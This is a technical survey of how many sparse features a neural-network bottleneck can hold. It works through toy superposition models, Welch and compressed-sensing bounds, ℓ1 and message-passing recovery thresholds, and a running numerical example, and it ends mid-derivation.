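# How many sparse features a bottleneck can hold: predicted capacity as a function of sparsity

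## The bottleneck model and what it means to hold a feature

A layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, its activation vector, to the next layer, and the length of that list is the layer's width. Interpretability researchers often treat the vector as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and when it is present it adds its own direction to the vector, scaled by how strongly it is present. A layer of width m has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but trained networks seem to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, which reduces accuracy, but the interference is rare because most features are absent from most inputs. A layer's capacity therefore depends on its width and on how often its features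 occur, and several groups have tried to write that dependence as a formula.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set up the small model that later theorists took over. The input is a vector x of n features. Each x_i is zero with probability 1 − p, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a value uniform on [0, 1]. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, m being smaller than n, compresses x into a hidden vector h = Wx. The readout applies the same matrix in reverse, adds a bias b_i to each output and replaces negative results by zero (the ReLU function):

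x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the expected squared error between x̂ and x. Column w_i of W is feature i's direction in the hidden space.

Elhage and colleagues also weight each feature's error by the feature's importance. Weighting all features equally, as Guo, Liu and Gore do in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), makes counting simpler. Assuming that features are independent is a stronger simplification. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes settings in which features are correlated and their overlap helps reconstruction instead of adding noise. A formula that uses only n, m and p leaves out this effect.

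### Why rare features can share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of unequal importance with m = 2, so each direction is an arrow in a plane. When every feature was always active, the two most important features had perpendicular arrows and the other three had none. At p = 0.2 four features had arrows, in two antipodal pairs, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one axis. At p = 0.1 all five had arrows, which pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

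A single antipodal pair is small enough to work out by hand, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, do so for features that are either 0 or 1. The hidden vector is one number, h = x₁ − x₂. The readout returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only x₁ is active, h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, which is correct, since the ReLU has removed the −1 that would otherwise have landed on the second output. The readout fails only when both features are active, because then h = 0 and both look absent. That happens with probability p², so the total squared error is 2p². Storing one feature exactly and always answering 0 for the other costs p. Sharing the dimension is cheaper whenever p < 1/2. (Against a better rival, which answers with the mean of the dropped feature and so pays p(1 − p), the break-even point moves to p = 1/3.)

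The pentagon needs the bias as well. Each of its arrows has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two arrows opposite. When one feature is active at value 1, the raw readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the two readings of 0.31 but also shrinks the correct reading to 0.69. Longer weight vectors can make up for that loss. Elhage and colleagues found small negative biases and weight vectors somewhat longer than 1 in their trained models.

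None of this works without the nonlinearity. For a model with no ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss, at equal importance, as

Σ_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²

The left-hand sum rewards representing a feature, the right-hand sum penalises overlap, and neither contains p. A single active feature causes an error in every output whose direction overlaps its own, so making features rarer reduces the benefit of representing them and the error from overlap in the same proportion. For the antipodal pair, Shi and colleagues find that the best linear readout explains exactly half the variance of each feature at every p, or one feature's worth in total. Their general bound likewise limits a linear readout to m features' worth of variance. A linear encoder followed by any linear decoder is a matrix of rank at most m, and such a matrix cannot approximate the n × n identity with a squared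 error below n − m. If each feature has variance σ², the total error is at least σ²(n − m). Storing m features perfectly and ignoring the rest achieves this minimum.

### Crosstalk and the Welch bound

Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j

The sum over the other features is the crosstalk. With more features than dimensions it cannot vanish for every input, and the Welch bound gives the least overlap that any arrangement can achieve. The derivation takes a few lines. Let all n directions have length one, and collect their inner products in the n × n matrix G = WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because W has only m rows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squares of the eigenvalues, which add up to the sum of all squared entries of G, total at least n²/m. Subtracting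 the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) others gives

mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n is much larger than m, this is about 1/m, the same as for random directions, so arranging the features carefully improves this measure very little.

Suppose a layer of width m = 1,000 must hold n = 100,000 features, each active with probability p = 0.001. On average k = pn = 100 features are active at once, give or take 10. By the Welch bound, the root-mean-square overlap between features is at least 0.031. Each overlap is small, but interference from 100 active features adds up. Guo and colleagues approximate this crosstalk as Gaussian noise whose variance is the product of the active count, the mean squared feature value (1/3 for values uniform on [0, 1]) and the mean squared overlap. Here the variance is 0.033, so the standard deviation is 0.18. *The Ball and the Box*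 (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same scaling for binary features, with interference of order √(k/m).

Noise of 0.18 causes some error in a feature that is active at 0.5, but it causes more in total across the 99,900 absent features, whose outputs should all be zero. A feature that is active one time in a thousand has a variance of only about 0.00033, so the crosstalk power on its output is about a hundred times its own variance. A readout that passed this noise through would do far worse than one that always output zero. The negative bias therefore has to remove nearly all of the noise while preserving the genuine signals, and the threshold this requires is one source of the logarithm in the capacity formula.

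### Nearly orthogonal directions are not enough

A popular argument counts nearly perpendicular directions instead. Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular in m dimensions, but the number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below some fixed ε grows exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues link this fact to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma on projecting points into fewer dimensions. Accordingly, Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, say that merely representing n features can take as few as O(log n) neurons. For 100,000 features the natural log of n is 11.5, so a modest multiple of 11.5 neurons would seem to be enough.

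The geometry is correct, but a cosine of ε only limits how much one active feature changes the reading of one other. When k features are active, their contributions add up to about ε√k if their signs are random, and to as much as εk if they all line up. At ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the typical crosstalk is 1, as large as a feature at full strength. To keep crosstalk small, ε must shrink like 1/√k, so the width needed to fit the directions grows in proportion to k.

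At the opposite extreme, two dimensions are enough for any number of features if exactly one is active at a time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) places the n directions evenly around a circle, so that the active feature always has the highest reading, and sets the bias to cut off the nearest neighbours and everything below them. Neighbouring directions are very close together when n is large, so exact recovery requires very large weights (directions of length about 22,500 for n = 100,000). The number of directions can therefore overestimate or underestimate capacity, which depends heavily on how many features are active at once.

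That number is not a constant. If each feature has a fixed chance p of being active, adding features adds active features, since k = pn. Elhage and colleagues make this point with a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. In various settings of that theory recovery is possible only if m is at least of order k log(n/k). With k held fixed, n could still grow exponentially in m. With k = pn the condition becomes m ≳ pn log(1/p), and the number of features is only linear in the width:

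n ~ m / (p log(1/p))

The claim to be examined gives a width of 100 × 6.9 ≈ 690 for the example, or about 145 features per dimension. At p = 0.01 it would give 22 features per dimension, and at p = 0.0001 about 1,090.

The ~ in m* ~ k log(n/k) leaves out a constant factor, and a factor of 2 or 4 would matter to anyone using the formula. Elhage and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit on capacity, because the decoders of compressed sensing are more powerful than one ReLU layer. Guo and colleagues arrive at the same expression as an estimate of the width at which a trained model begins to represent every feature.

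### Criteria for holding a feature

How well the formula works depends on what counts as holding a feature. Researchers use at least five tests, all of which concern storage, and in the running example these give widths that differ by a factor of ten or more. Computing new features from stored ones is harder. Adler and Shavit show that for a broad class of problems, a network of m neurons can compute at most O(m²/log m) features, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) likewise puts the number that a layer can both store and compute with at around m².

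The easiest test to apply to a trained toy model is whether the feature has a direction. Elhage and colleagues look at the length ‖w_i‖, which is near 1 for a represented feature and near 0 for an ignored one. Guo and colleagues use the lengths to count represented features with (Σ‖w_i‖²)² / Σ‖w_i‖⁴, which equals r when r directions have the same length and the rest have length zero. Their critical width m* is the smallest width at which no group of features is ignored. They estimate m* by comparing the error from representing a feature with the error from leaving it out, which equals the feature's variance. The two errors are of the same order at the critical width, so a feature can pass this test while the readout explains only a modest part of its variance.

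Shi and colleagues, following *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, instead fix a tolerance ε and require

R² = 1 − E[(x̂_i − x_i)²] / Var(x_i) ≥ 1 − ε

for each feature. An antipodal pair of binary features passes when p ≤ ε/(1 + ε), so at ε = 0.1 the features must be active less than about 9% of the time. In the running example R² ≥ 0.9 means a mean squared error below 0.000033 per feature. The capacity that results depends on ε, and a capacity quoted without one is hard to interpret.

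Support recovery instead requires the readout to be positive for exactly the active features, whatever values it gives them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies it for inputs of zeros and ones, since no threshold could reliably detect arbitrarily small values. In the typical-case version, each feature is active independently with probability p, and the readout must get the whole pattern right with high probability, including all 99,900 zeros in the running example. A readout that gave one inactive feature a value of 0.1 on every input but was otherwise perfect would fail support recovery every time, yet its squared error would be about 0.03% of the total variance if active features are uniform on [0, 1]. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove typical-case recovery for active counts up to order m/log n, which for the example means a width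 of order k log n ≈ 1,150 before constants.

Li and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "typical". One requires the expected number of wrong outputs to tend to zero, and the other requires the probability that all outputs are correct to tend to one. The first can be stricter, because a rare input may produce many errors at once and so raise the expected count. For a readout that computes the AND of every pair of features, the two requirements differ by a factor of two in width when k is very small compared with n.

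Worst-case recovery means succeeding on every input with at most k active features. In some of these inputs, the active features' overlaps with feature i all have the same sign, so the crosstalk grows like k/√m rather than √(k/m). Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that the ReLU readout then tolerates only about √m active features, even with the best-spread directions. The width must therefore be of order k², or 10,000 in the example, ignoring constant factors. This width matters only if someone needs the worst-case guarantee, since such combinations almost never occur in a model whose features are independent.

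The most generous test is whether any decoder at all, not just the ReLU readout, could recover x from h. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example that fails even this test. They place red, green and blue at 120-degree angles in a plane, so a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point, and no decoder can tell them apart unless at most two of the three colours may be active. The test can also be too easy, because one real number of unlimited precision could store all 100,000 binary features as its digits. It needs a limit on precision or on the kind of encoding before it yields a useful capacity. The optimisation-based decoders of compressed sensing, which search for the sparsest x consistent with h, lie between an arbitrary decoder and the ReLU readout. With a suitable W they recover every k-sparse input from a width of order k log(n/k), as Shi and colleagues note, so the k² in the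 worst case comes from reading the features in one step, not from the hidden vector losing them.

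## Lower bounds on width from counting and compressed sensing

Counting how many different inputs must have distinguishable hidden vectors gives a width of order k log(n/k), and the capacity formula follows from this width.

### Counting activity patterns

Take binary features with exactly k of them active. A decoder can name the active set only if different sets produce hidden vectors that it can tell apart, so what matters is the number of sets, C(n, k). When k is much smaller than n there are about n^k ordered lists of k features, and each set appears in k! orders. Since log k! is about k log k − k,

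log C(n, k) ≈ k log n − (k log k − k) = k log(n/k) + k

In the running example, the ordered lists contribute 1,151 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logs, equal to 1.44 bits). Subtracting 364 nats for the orderings leaves 787 nats, or 1,136 bits. The leading term k log(n/k) alone is 691 nats.

If each hidden dimension carries at most b bits, the width must be at least 1,136/b. The value of b depends on the assumed precision. Shi and colleagues assume that each hidden coordinate lies between −R and R and that a decoder cannot distinguish values closer than δ. At most (1 + 2R/δ)^m hidden vectors are then distinguishable, so b = log₂(1 + 2R/δ). The minimum width is 1,136 at one bit per dimension, 284 at four bits and 142 at eight bits. The formula's width of 691 corresponds to 1.64 bits per dimension. The counting argument doesn't determine that value, so it gives the form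 of the formula but not its constant.

*Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024), a short informal note, gives the one-bit version of the bound, in which a hidden vector of m bits needs m ≥ k(log(n/k) − 1). It approximates C(n, k) by (n/(ek))^k instead of the usual (en/k)^k, so the bound is valid but about 2k nats weaker than it could be. It then rewrites the bound as Ω(k log n), meaning at least some constant times k log n, assuming k ≤ n^0.99.

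That condition matters here. With k fixed, or growing slowly, log(n/k) and log n differ only by a constant factor. With p fixed, k = pn eventually passes n^0.99, and log(n/k) stays at log(1/p) however large n becomes. Doubling the number of features doubles both n and k and leaves their ratio alone, so the number of bits also doubles. The same thing is visible feature by feature. An independent feature with activation probability p has entropy

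H(p) = p log(1/p) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − p)) ≈ p log(1/p) + p

which is 0.0079 nats at p = 0.001, and n such features have n times as much (791 nats in the example). In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues read the formula in this way: log(1/p) is the surprisal of finding a given feature active, and pn is the expected number of such surprises. What a feature costs depends on its own rarity and not on how many other features exist. Naming an active feature by its full index would cost log n, or 11.5 nats, but the order of the names carries no information, and dropping it brings the cost down to 7.9.

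Solving for n gives n ≤ m·b·log 2 / (p log(1/p) + p). Dropping the constant b log 2 and the smaller term p gives the formula n ~ m/(p log(1/p)), which only makes sense for small p. Because p log(1/p) peaks at p = 1/e and then falls, the formula would give about ten features per dimension at p = 0.9, more than at p = 0.1.

### The sparse-recovery bound

Compressed sensing puts a requirement on robustness in the place of an assumed number of bits. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, consider a decoder that receives h = Wx and returns an estimate x̂ satisfying

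‖x − x̂‖₁ ≤ C · min ‖x − x′‖₁, with the minimum over all k-sparse x′

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The guarantee has to hold for every x, including vectors that are not sparse. If x has k large entries and a tail of small ones, the error may be at most C times the size of the tail. Random matrices were already known to achieve this with a width of order k log(n/k). Do Ba and colleagues prove that no matrix and no decoder can do better than that order.

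The proof for a fixed W is a packing argument. Choose a set Y of binary vectors with k ones each, any two of which differ in at least k places. Around each one put a small ball, in the ‖·‖₁ sense, of radius γk with γ = 1/(3 + 2C). Suppose the images of two balls under W overlapped, so that some point near y and some point near ȳ gave the same hidden vector. The decoder would have to return one answer for both, and the guarantee would put that answer within (1 + C)γk of y and of ȳ. Then y and ȳ would differ by at most (2 + 2C)/(3 + 2C) · k, which is less than k, and this contradicts the choice of Y. So the images of the balls are disjoint. They also all lie inside the image of one larger ball of radius (1 + γ)k. Volumes in m dimensions scale as the m-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^m = (4 + 2C)^m balls fit, and therefore

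m ≥ log|Y| / log(4 + 2C)

This has the same form as the precision count, with 4 + 2C in place of 1 + 2R/δ. The tolerance for small errors determines how many levels can usefully be distinguished in each dimension. At C = 1, each dimension has six such levels, or 2.6 bits.

A standard result from coding theory guarantees a set Y with log|Y| of at least (1 − H_q(1/2)) k log q, where q is n/k rounded down and H_q is the entropy function for an alphabet of q symbols. In the running example, 1 − H_q(1/2) is 0.40, so log|Y| is at least 276 nats. The theorem then rules out widths below 154 at C = 1 and below 87 at C = 10, compared with 691 from the usual formula. The order of growth is the same, but the constant that Do Ba and colleagues can prove is four to eight times smaller than the constant of 1 that people tend to read into the formula.

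The bound also covers schemes that draw W at random and succeed on each x with probability 3/4. The proof uses such a scheme to send a message. The sender adds up log n sparse vectors at geometrically increasing scales, which packs about k log(n/k) · log n bits into a single x. The receiver can recover the vectors one at a time from h, and each entry of h can carry only O(log n) bits, so m must be at least of order k log(n/k). This argument relies on a limit on one-way communication. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) proves the simplest version, in which Alice holds a string of bits and Bob wants one bit whose position Alice does not know. Alice's message must grow in proportion to the length of the string, even if Bob may err with constant probability. Do Ba and colleagues use a closely related problem. The proof counts messages and puts no limit on Bob's computing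 power, so a better decoder does not help.

Two observations by Do Ba and colleagues show how much the logarithm depends on their setting. First, a nonlinear encoder can store the k largest entries with their indices, which takes O(k) numbers. Second, a linear encoder also needs only O(k) dimensions if the tail of x is random instead of adversarial. For this result, they draw the tail uniformly from a ball like those in the proof and let the decoder search for the sparse vector whose image lies closest to h. A random tail has a very small Euclidean length, so each dimension can carry many more bits than in the worst case. The toy model has no tail because its inactive features are exactly zero, and in that noiseless setting the logarithm can disappear if the decoder is unrestricted.

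### The theorem in the appendix of *Toy Models of Superposition*

Elhage and colleagues apply this bound to the toy model. They write the model as T(x) = ReLU(W₂W₁x − b), with separate matrices for encoding and reading, so the tied model is a special case. Their theorem assumes that ‖T(x) − x‖₂ ≤ ε for all x, where ε is sufficiently small and ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. It also assumes that W₁ has the restricted isometry property, which means that W₁ multiplies the squared length of every k-sparse vector by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Under these assumptions, m = Ω(k log(n/k)).

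The proof turns the model into a compressed-sensing decoder. Given h, compute the model's output, keep its k largest entries, and then find the vector on those k positions that reproduces h exactly and lies closest to the output. If ε is small enough, the k largest entries of the output sit where the k largest entries of x sit, and the extra step removes the remaining error. The model plus this clean-up is then a sparse-recovery algorithm, and the Do Ba bound applies to it. Finally they set k to a constant times the expected active count. In their notation, with S = 1 − p, this gives

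m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S))

which is m = Ω(pn log(1/p)).

"All x" has to mean all sparse or nearly sparse x. If m is smaller than n, W₁ sends some nonzero vector v to zero, so T gives the same output for x and x + v, and no model can recover every dense input to high accuracy. But accurate recovery of exactly sparse inputs does not by itself imply the log(1/p) factor. Do Ba and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Dai and Milenkovic, for integer-valued k-sparse signals with bounded measurement noise, that is only of order k log n / log k. With k = pn, the ratio log n / log k tends to 1 as n grows, so the bound is of order k, with no log(1/p) factor.

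The log(n/k) factor in the lower bound comes from the restricted isometry property. The proof uses a set of binary vectors with k/2 ones that differ pairwise in at least k/2 places. Their differences are k-sparse, so W₁ keeps their images well apart, while the images all stay inside a ball of comparable radius. The number of such points that fit in m dimensions is at most exponential in m, with a base that depends only on δ. Comparing this limit with the number of such vectors gives m ≥ c·k log(n/k) for some constant c. The argument doesn't use the ReLU readout, so the theorem is mostly about well-conditioned encoders, and it applies to a trained model only if training produces one.

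Trained models often lack this property. A feature that the model ignores has a zero column in W₁, so an input with only that feature active is mapped to zero. Elhage and colleagues list this among the differences from compressed sensing, because their model learns its encoder and will often ignore many features to make others easier to recover. This failure alone is harmless, because the argument can be rerun on only the represented features. Antipodal pairs, one of the arrangements that training favors, are a more serious problem. Two equal features in an antipodal pair cancel, so the property fails for every k ≥ 2. It also fails for pentagons, tetrahedra and the other small shapes, because any block of r dimensions that holds more than r features sends some nonzero vector with at most r + 1 nonzero entries to zero. Training still produces these shapes because the colliding patterns are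 rare. If all 100,000 features in the running example came in antipodal pairs, only about 5% of inputs would contain both members of any pair.

The accuracy assumption is also much stricter than the training objective. For a k-sparse x, ε has to be small compared with the smallest active value, or the k largest outputs may not correspond to the active features. (The appendix states the condition in terms of the (k+1)th largest entry of x, but that entry is zero for a k-sparse vector, so the proof must need the gap between the kth and (k+1)th entries.) Among 100 values drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the smallest is typically about 0.01. A readout that explained 90% of every feature's variance would have an error vector of length about 1.8, nearly two hundred times that. Training on average error also doesn't guarantee a small error on every input.

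k must also be slightly larger than pn for the theorem to cover essentially all inputs, because the active count varies. In the example, it varies by about 10 around its mean of 100. Taking k = 130, three standard deviations above the mean, raises k log(n/k) from 691 to 864. This doesn't change the scaling, so it matters only when using the formula for a numerical estimate.

If a model satisfies the assumptions, then m ≥ c·pn log(1/p), so its capacity is bounded by n ≤ m/(c·p log(1/p)). With the constant that Do Ba and colleagues prove at C = 1, the ceiling in the running example is 649 features per dimension, compared with 145 when c = 1. A model that held 400 features per dimension would be consistent with the theorem, and so would one that held three. Predicting capacity would also require an argument that training reaches the ceiling, which the theorem does not provide. The ceiling does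 not strictly apply to models that fail the assumptions, because a model that recovers features only partially may represent more of them than one that must recover them all correctly.

Under its assumptions, the bound shows that capacity at fixed p grows at most linearly in m. Elhage and colleagues call this good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. They are less happy that the number of features the bound allows rises so steeply as features become rarer, and they hope this is an artifact of the proof techniques. The counting argument suggests that it is not, at least for decoders in general, because rare features carry little information.

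### ℓ1 recovery and the Donoho–Tanner transition

The bounds so far have loose constants, but the constant is known exactly for one practical decoder, ℓ1 recovery. It returns the vector x′ with the smallest ‖x′‖₁ among those that satisfy Wx′ = h. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it efficiently, whereas finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries means searching through subsets of entries. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, work out when the ℓ1 solution is also the sparsest one for a W with random Gaussian entries.

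Their method is geometric. The vectors with ‖x‖₁ ≤ 1 form a polytope whose corners are the standard basis vectors and their negatives. A k-sparse x, scaled so that ‖x‖₁ = 1, lies on the face whose k corners match its active features and their signs. Applying W projects the polytope into m dimensions, where some faces stay on the boundary and others end up in the interior. If the face containing x stays on the boundary, no other vector with the same image has an equally small ℓ1 norm, so ℓ1 recovery returns x exactly. If the face ends up in the interior, a vector with a smaller ℓ1 norm also maps to h, and recovery fails. The fraction of activity patterns that ℓ1 recovery handles is therefore the fraction of faces that stay on the boundary, and formulas for the expected number of such faces already existed.

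When n is much larger than m, the typical face survives if m exceeds 2k log(n/m) by any fixed percentage and does not survive if m falls short by any fixed percentage. The width m appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it. In the running example, m = 200 log(100,000/m), which gives m ≈ 935. Dividing the condition by n gives m/n = 2p log(n/m), so n/m depends only on p and the capacity is again linear in the width. Each entry below is in features per dimension.

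| p | Formula, 1/(p log(1/p)) | Counting ceiling at one bit per dimension | Ceiling from Do Ba and colleagues, C = 1 | ℓ1 threshold from Donoho and Tanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 12 | 111 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 145 | 88 | 649 | 107 |
| 0.0001 | 1,090 | 679 | 4,580 | 755 |

The ℓ1 threshold differs from the formula by at most about a third across two orders of magnitude in p. It is the only column in the table that describes what a specific decoder achieves on typical inputs. The result is asymptotic, but Donoho and Tanner find that it closely matches the exact threshold for m/n between 0.001 and 0.01, and the running example, at 0.0093, falls just inside that range.

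The leading constant is the same whether the active values are all positive or have mixed signs. Donoho and Tanner call this surprising because the two cases differ substantially at moderate compression: with m = n/2, typical recovery works up to k = 0.56m for nonnegative values but only up to 0.38m for signed ones. Requiring recovery of every k-sparse input, rather than nearly every one, multiplies the leading constant by e. For nonnegative features, the asymptotic formula then gives a width of about 1,570 in the example, and the true width is somewhat higher because the formula converges slowly. The worst-case guarantee therefore roughly doubles the width that ℓ1 recovery needs, a far smaller increase than for the one-step ReLU readout.

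A decoder with unlimited computing time can recover a k-sparse x exactly from 2k + 1 = 201 random measurements, with no logarithmic factor, but it would have to search some 10^342 candidate sets. The measurements must then carry at least 5.7 bits each, which is easy with real numbers of unlimited precision.

Elhage and colleagues notice that their toy model also has abrupt transitions, and they call the parallel with compressed sensing suspicious. The connection is not straightforward, because the Donoho–Tanner transition concerns recovery of the whole vector with a random encoder, while the toy model's transitions concern whether training gives an individual feature a direction.

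### What a single ReLU step leaves out

ℓ1 recovery estimates all the features jointly, and the ReLU readout estimates each one alone. The difference is easiest to see in iterative soft thresholding, a standard method for a close relative of the ℓ1 problem. For nonnegative features it repeats the step

x̂ ← ReLU(x̂ + Wᵀ(h − Wx̂) − λ)

with a small threshold λ. Starting from x̂ = 0, the first pass gives ReLU(Wᵀh − λ), which is exactly the toy model's readout with bias −λ. The later passes subtract what the current estimate already explains and look again at the remainder. The crosstalk from a strong feature shrinks once the estimate includes that feature. The toy model stops after the first pass, so all of the crosstalk is still there. At m = 935 its standard deviation is about 0.19 on each of the 100,000 outputs, at a width where ℓ1 recovery makes no error on a typical input.

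The two decoders also treat small values differently. Whether ℓ1 recovery succeeds depends on which face x lies on, meaning which features are active and with what signs, but not on their magnitudes. When it succeeds, it recovers a feature active at 0.01 as exactly 0.01, whereas a ReLU with a negative bias sets it to zero.

The network itself cannot use the features at a width of 935, because its next layer does not solve a linear program. That width may be more useful to researchers who decode the network's activations from outside. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) relies on compressed-sensing guarantees in this way, with sparse coding as the decoder. However, the threshold assumes that W is known, and researchers usually have to estimate the directions as well.

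Noise narrows the gap between the decoders. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008) show in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* that any algorithm needs m = Ω(k log(n − k)) to recover the active set exactly from noisy measurements. They also show that a one-step method, which correlates h with every column of W and keeps the best matches, achieves the same scaling. In *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, Wainwright finds a sharp threshold for the Lasso, the version of ℓ1 recovery that allows for noise. The threshold is about m = 2k log(n − k) for the simplest random matrices, or 2,300 in the example.

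Here the logarithm does contain n, because even a decoder that already knew k − 1 of the active features would have to distinguish the last one from nearly n inactive ones, and a single mistake counts as failure. At fixed p the required width therefore grows slightly faster than n, so capacity is not quite linear in m. The constants that Fletcher and colleagues derive also depend on how small the weakest active feature is relative to the average. With values uniform on [0, 1], the weakest of 100 active features is about 0.01, which makes those constants very large. Exact recovery of the active set is therefore a poor target for the toy model as Elhage and colleagues define it.

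## What information theory allows when any decoder may be used

The counting bound needs a limit on how many bits each hidden dimension carries. Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari (2011), in *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing*, point out that noiseless real-valued measurements have no such limit. If the decoder may be any function of the hidden vector h, the necessary width depends on whether the features are continuous or discrete and on how noisy h is.

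### Continuous features without noise

For continuous values the relevant quantity is the information dimension, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. To compute it for a random number X, round X down to a multiple of 1/M, take the entropy of the result, divide by log M and let M grow:

d(X) = lim H(⌊MX⌋) / log M

A number spread evenly over [0, 1] has entropy log M after rounding, so its information dimension is 1. If X can take only finitely many values, the entropy stops growing once the rounding separates them, and the information dimension is 0. A toy-model feature falls in between. Its rounded value carries H(p) nats about whether the feature is active and, with probability p, another log M nats about how active it is:

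H(⌊MX⌋) ≈ H(p) + p log M

Dividing by log M makes the H(p) term vanish in the limit, which leaves d(X) = p.

Wu and Verdú (2011), in *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, prove that the width needed per feature is p when the features are independent and each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise follows some probability density. If m/n stays above p as n grows, a linear encoder and a suitable decoder recover the whole vector with an error probability that tends to zero. No linear encoder works below p, and neither does a nonlinear encoder if its decoder is Lipschitz, meaning that the decoder magnifies changes in h by at most a fixed factor. So n can approach m/p, with no logarithmic factor. In the running example, that is 1,000 features per dimension instead of 145, and a width just above 100 instead of 691.

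This works because one extra equation is enough to rule out wrong guesses about which features are active. *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2011) describes the search. Suppose exactly 100 features are active and h has 101 coordinates. For each candidate set of 100 features, the decoder tries to solve the 101 equations for the 100 unknown values. The true set gives a solution. A wrong set gives one only if h lies in that set's 100-dimensional subspace, which has probability zero when the values come from a density. There are finitely many sets, so almost surely only the true one has a solution. The 2k + 1 dimensions mentioned earlier guarantee recovery of every k-sparse x. Allowing failure on a set of inputs with probability zero cuts that number roughly in half.

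This decoder is extremely fragile near the limit. Wu and Verdú give an explicit bound on the magnification factor that a good decoder needs when W is random. Rescaled to directions of length one, it is

L = m/(m − k) · (m/k)^(k/(m−k)) · exp(nH(p)/(m − k) + 1/2)

In the example, L is about 10 at the formula's width of 691, 22 at a width of 500, 18,000 at 200 and 10^36 at 110. The exponent stays moderate only if m − k is comparable to nH(p), which again means a width of order pn log(1/p). L is an upper bound, and Wu and Verdú suspect that it is far from the best possible. A non-rigorous calculation from statistical physics suggests that, in the limit of zero noise, the ratio of error to noise grows only like k/(m − k). But a hidden vector with a fixed amount of noise behaves differently, as the channel limits below show.

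### Message-passing decoders

Message-passing decoders replace the exhaustive search with a loop much like iterative soft thresholding. Approximate message passing, the version that Donoho and colleagues analyse, replaces the soft threshold on each coordinate with the best estimate of the feature given a noisy reading and the known distribution of its values. It also adds a correction from the previous round to the unexplained part of h.

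With an ordinary random W, this loop does not reach the limit. Krzakala and colleagues calculate that for features active 40% of the time with Gaussian values, their message-passing decoder needs m/n of about 0.59, although 0.40 is enough in principle. Below 0.59 the loop settles on a wrong answer. They compare this to a liquid that stays liquid below its freezing point because no crystal has formed for the rest to grow from.

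Their remedy is to build a seed into the encoder. They divide the features and the dimensions into blocks, give the first block of features a larger share of the dimensions, and let each block overlap slightly with its neighbours. The decoder recovers the first block easily. It then subtracts that block's contribution from h, which makes the next block easier to recover, and so on through the blocks. In simulations with 20 blocks, the required width was close to k and got closer as n grew. Donoho and colleagues proved that for matrices of this kind, which they call spatially coupled, a width of k + o(n) is enough, and that with a little noise the squared error stays proportional to the noise variance.

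The o(n) term matters at realistic sizes. Its share of n shrinks to zero as n grows, but 0.1% of 100,000 features is already 100 dimensions, as many as k. Donoho and colleagues state that their guarantees are asymptotic. Their decoder also needs the distribution of the feature values, although a good approximation is enough. The heuristic calculations in *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (2012) suggest that seeded matrices stay close to optimal even when the decoder doesn't have this distribution.

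This structure does not increase how much the hidden vector can store. Wu and Verdú show that an ordinary Gaussian W reaches the same limit with an ideal decoder, so the seed only makes decoding computationally practical.

### Partial reconstruction does not beat m/p

A model might still hold many more than m/p features if each feature needed only a partial reconstruction. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, rule this out for a broad class of data. Their model is the toy model with no bias and with a power function in place of the ReLU. They measure how much it reduces the squared error compared with always answering zero:

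V = E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖² = E[2⟨x, x̂⟩ − ‖x̂‖²]

For features with mean zero, V is the explained variance. Each feature is the product of a value and a 0-or-1 activity. The activities may follow any pattern, correlated or not, as long as they are independent of the values. The values have a joint density e^(−U) that is symmetric about zero, and the curvature of U lies between 1/K and K in every direction, a condition the paper calls strongly log-concave. Independent standard Gaussian values have K = 1.

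The proof fixes the active set S and then asks how much h can reveal about the values. Where a feature is inactive, x_i is zero and its contribution to V is −x̂_i², which can only hurt. Dropping those terms leaves a problem with |S| features that are all active, which amounts to giving the decoder S for free. Next, x̂ depends on x only through the m directions that W reads, so x can be replaced in the formula by its average given those readings, u = E[x | h]. For any vectors u and v, 2⟨u, v⟩ − ‖v‖² ≤ ‖u‖², and therefore

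V ≤ E‖E[x | h]‖²

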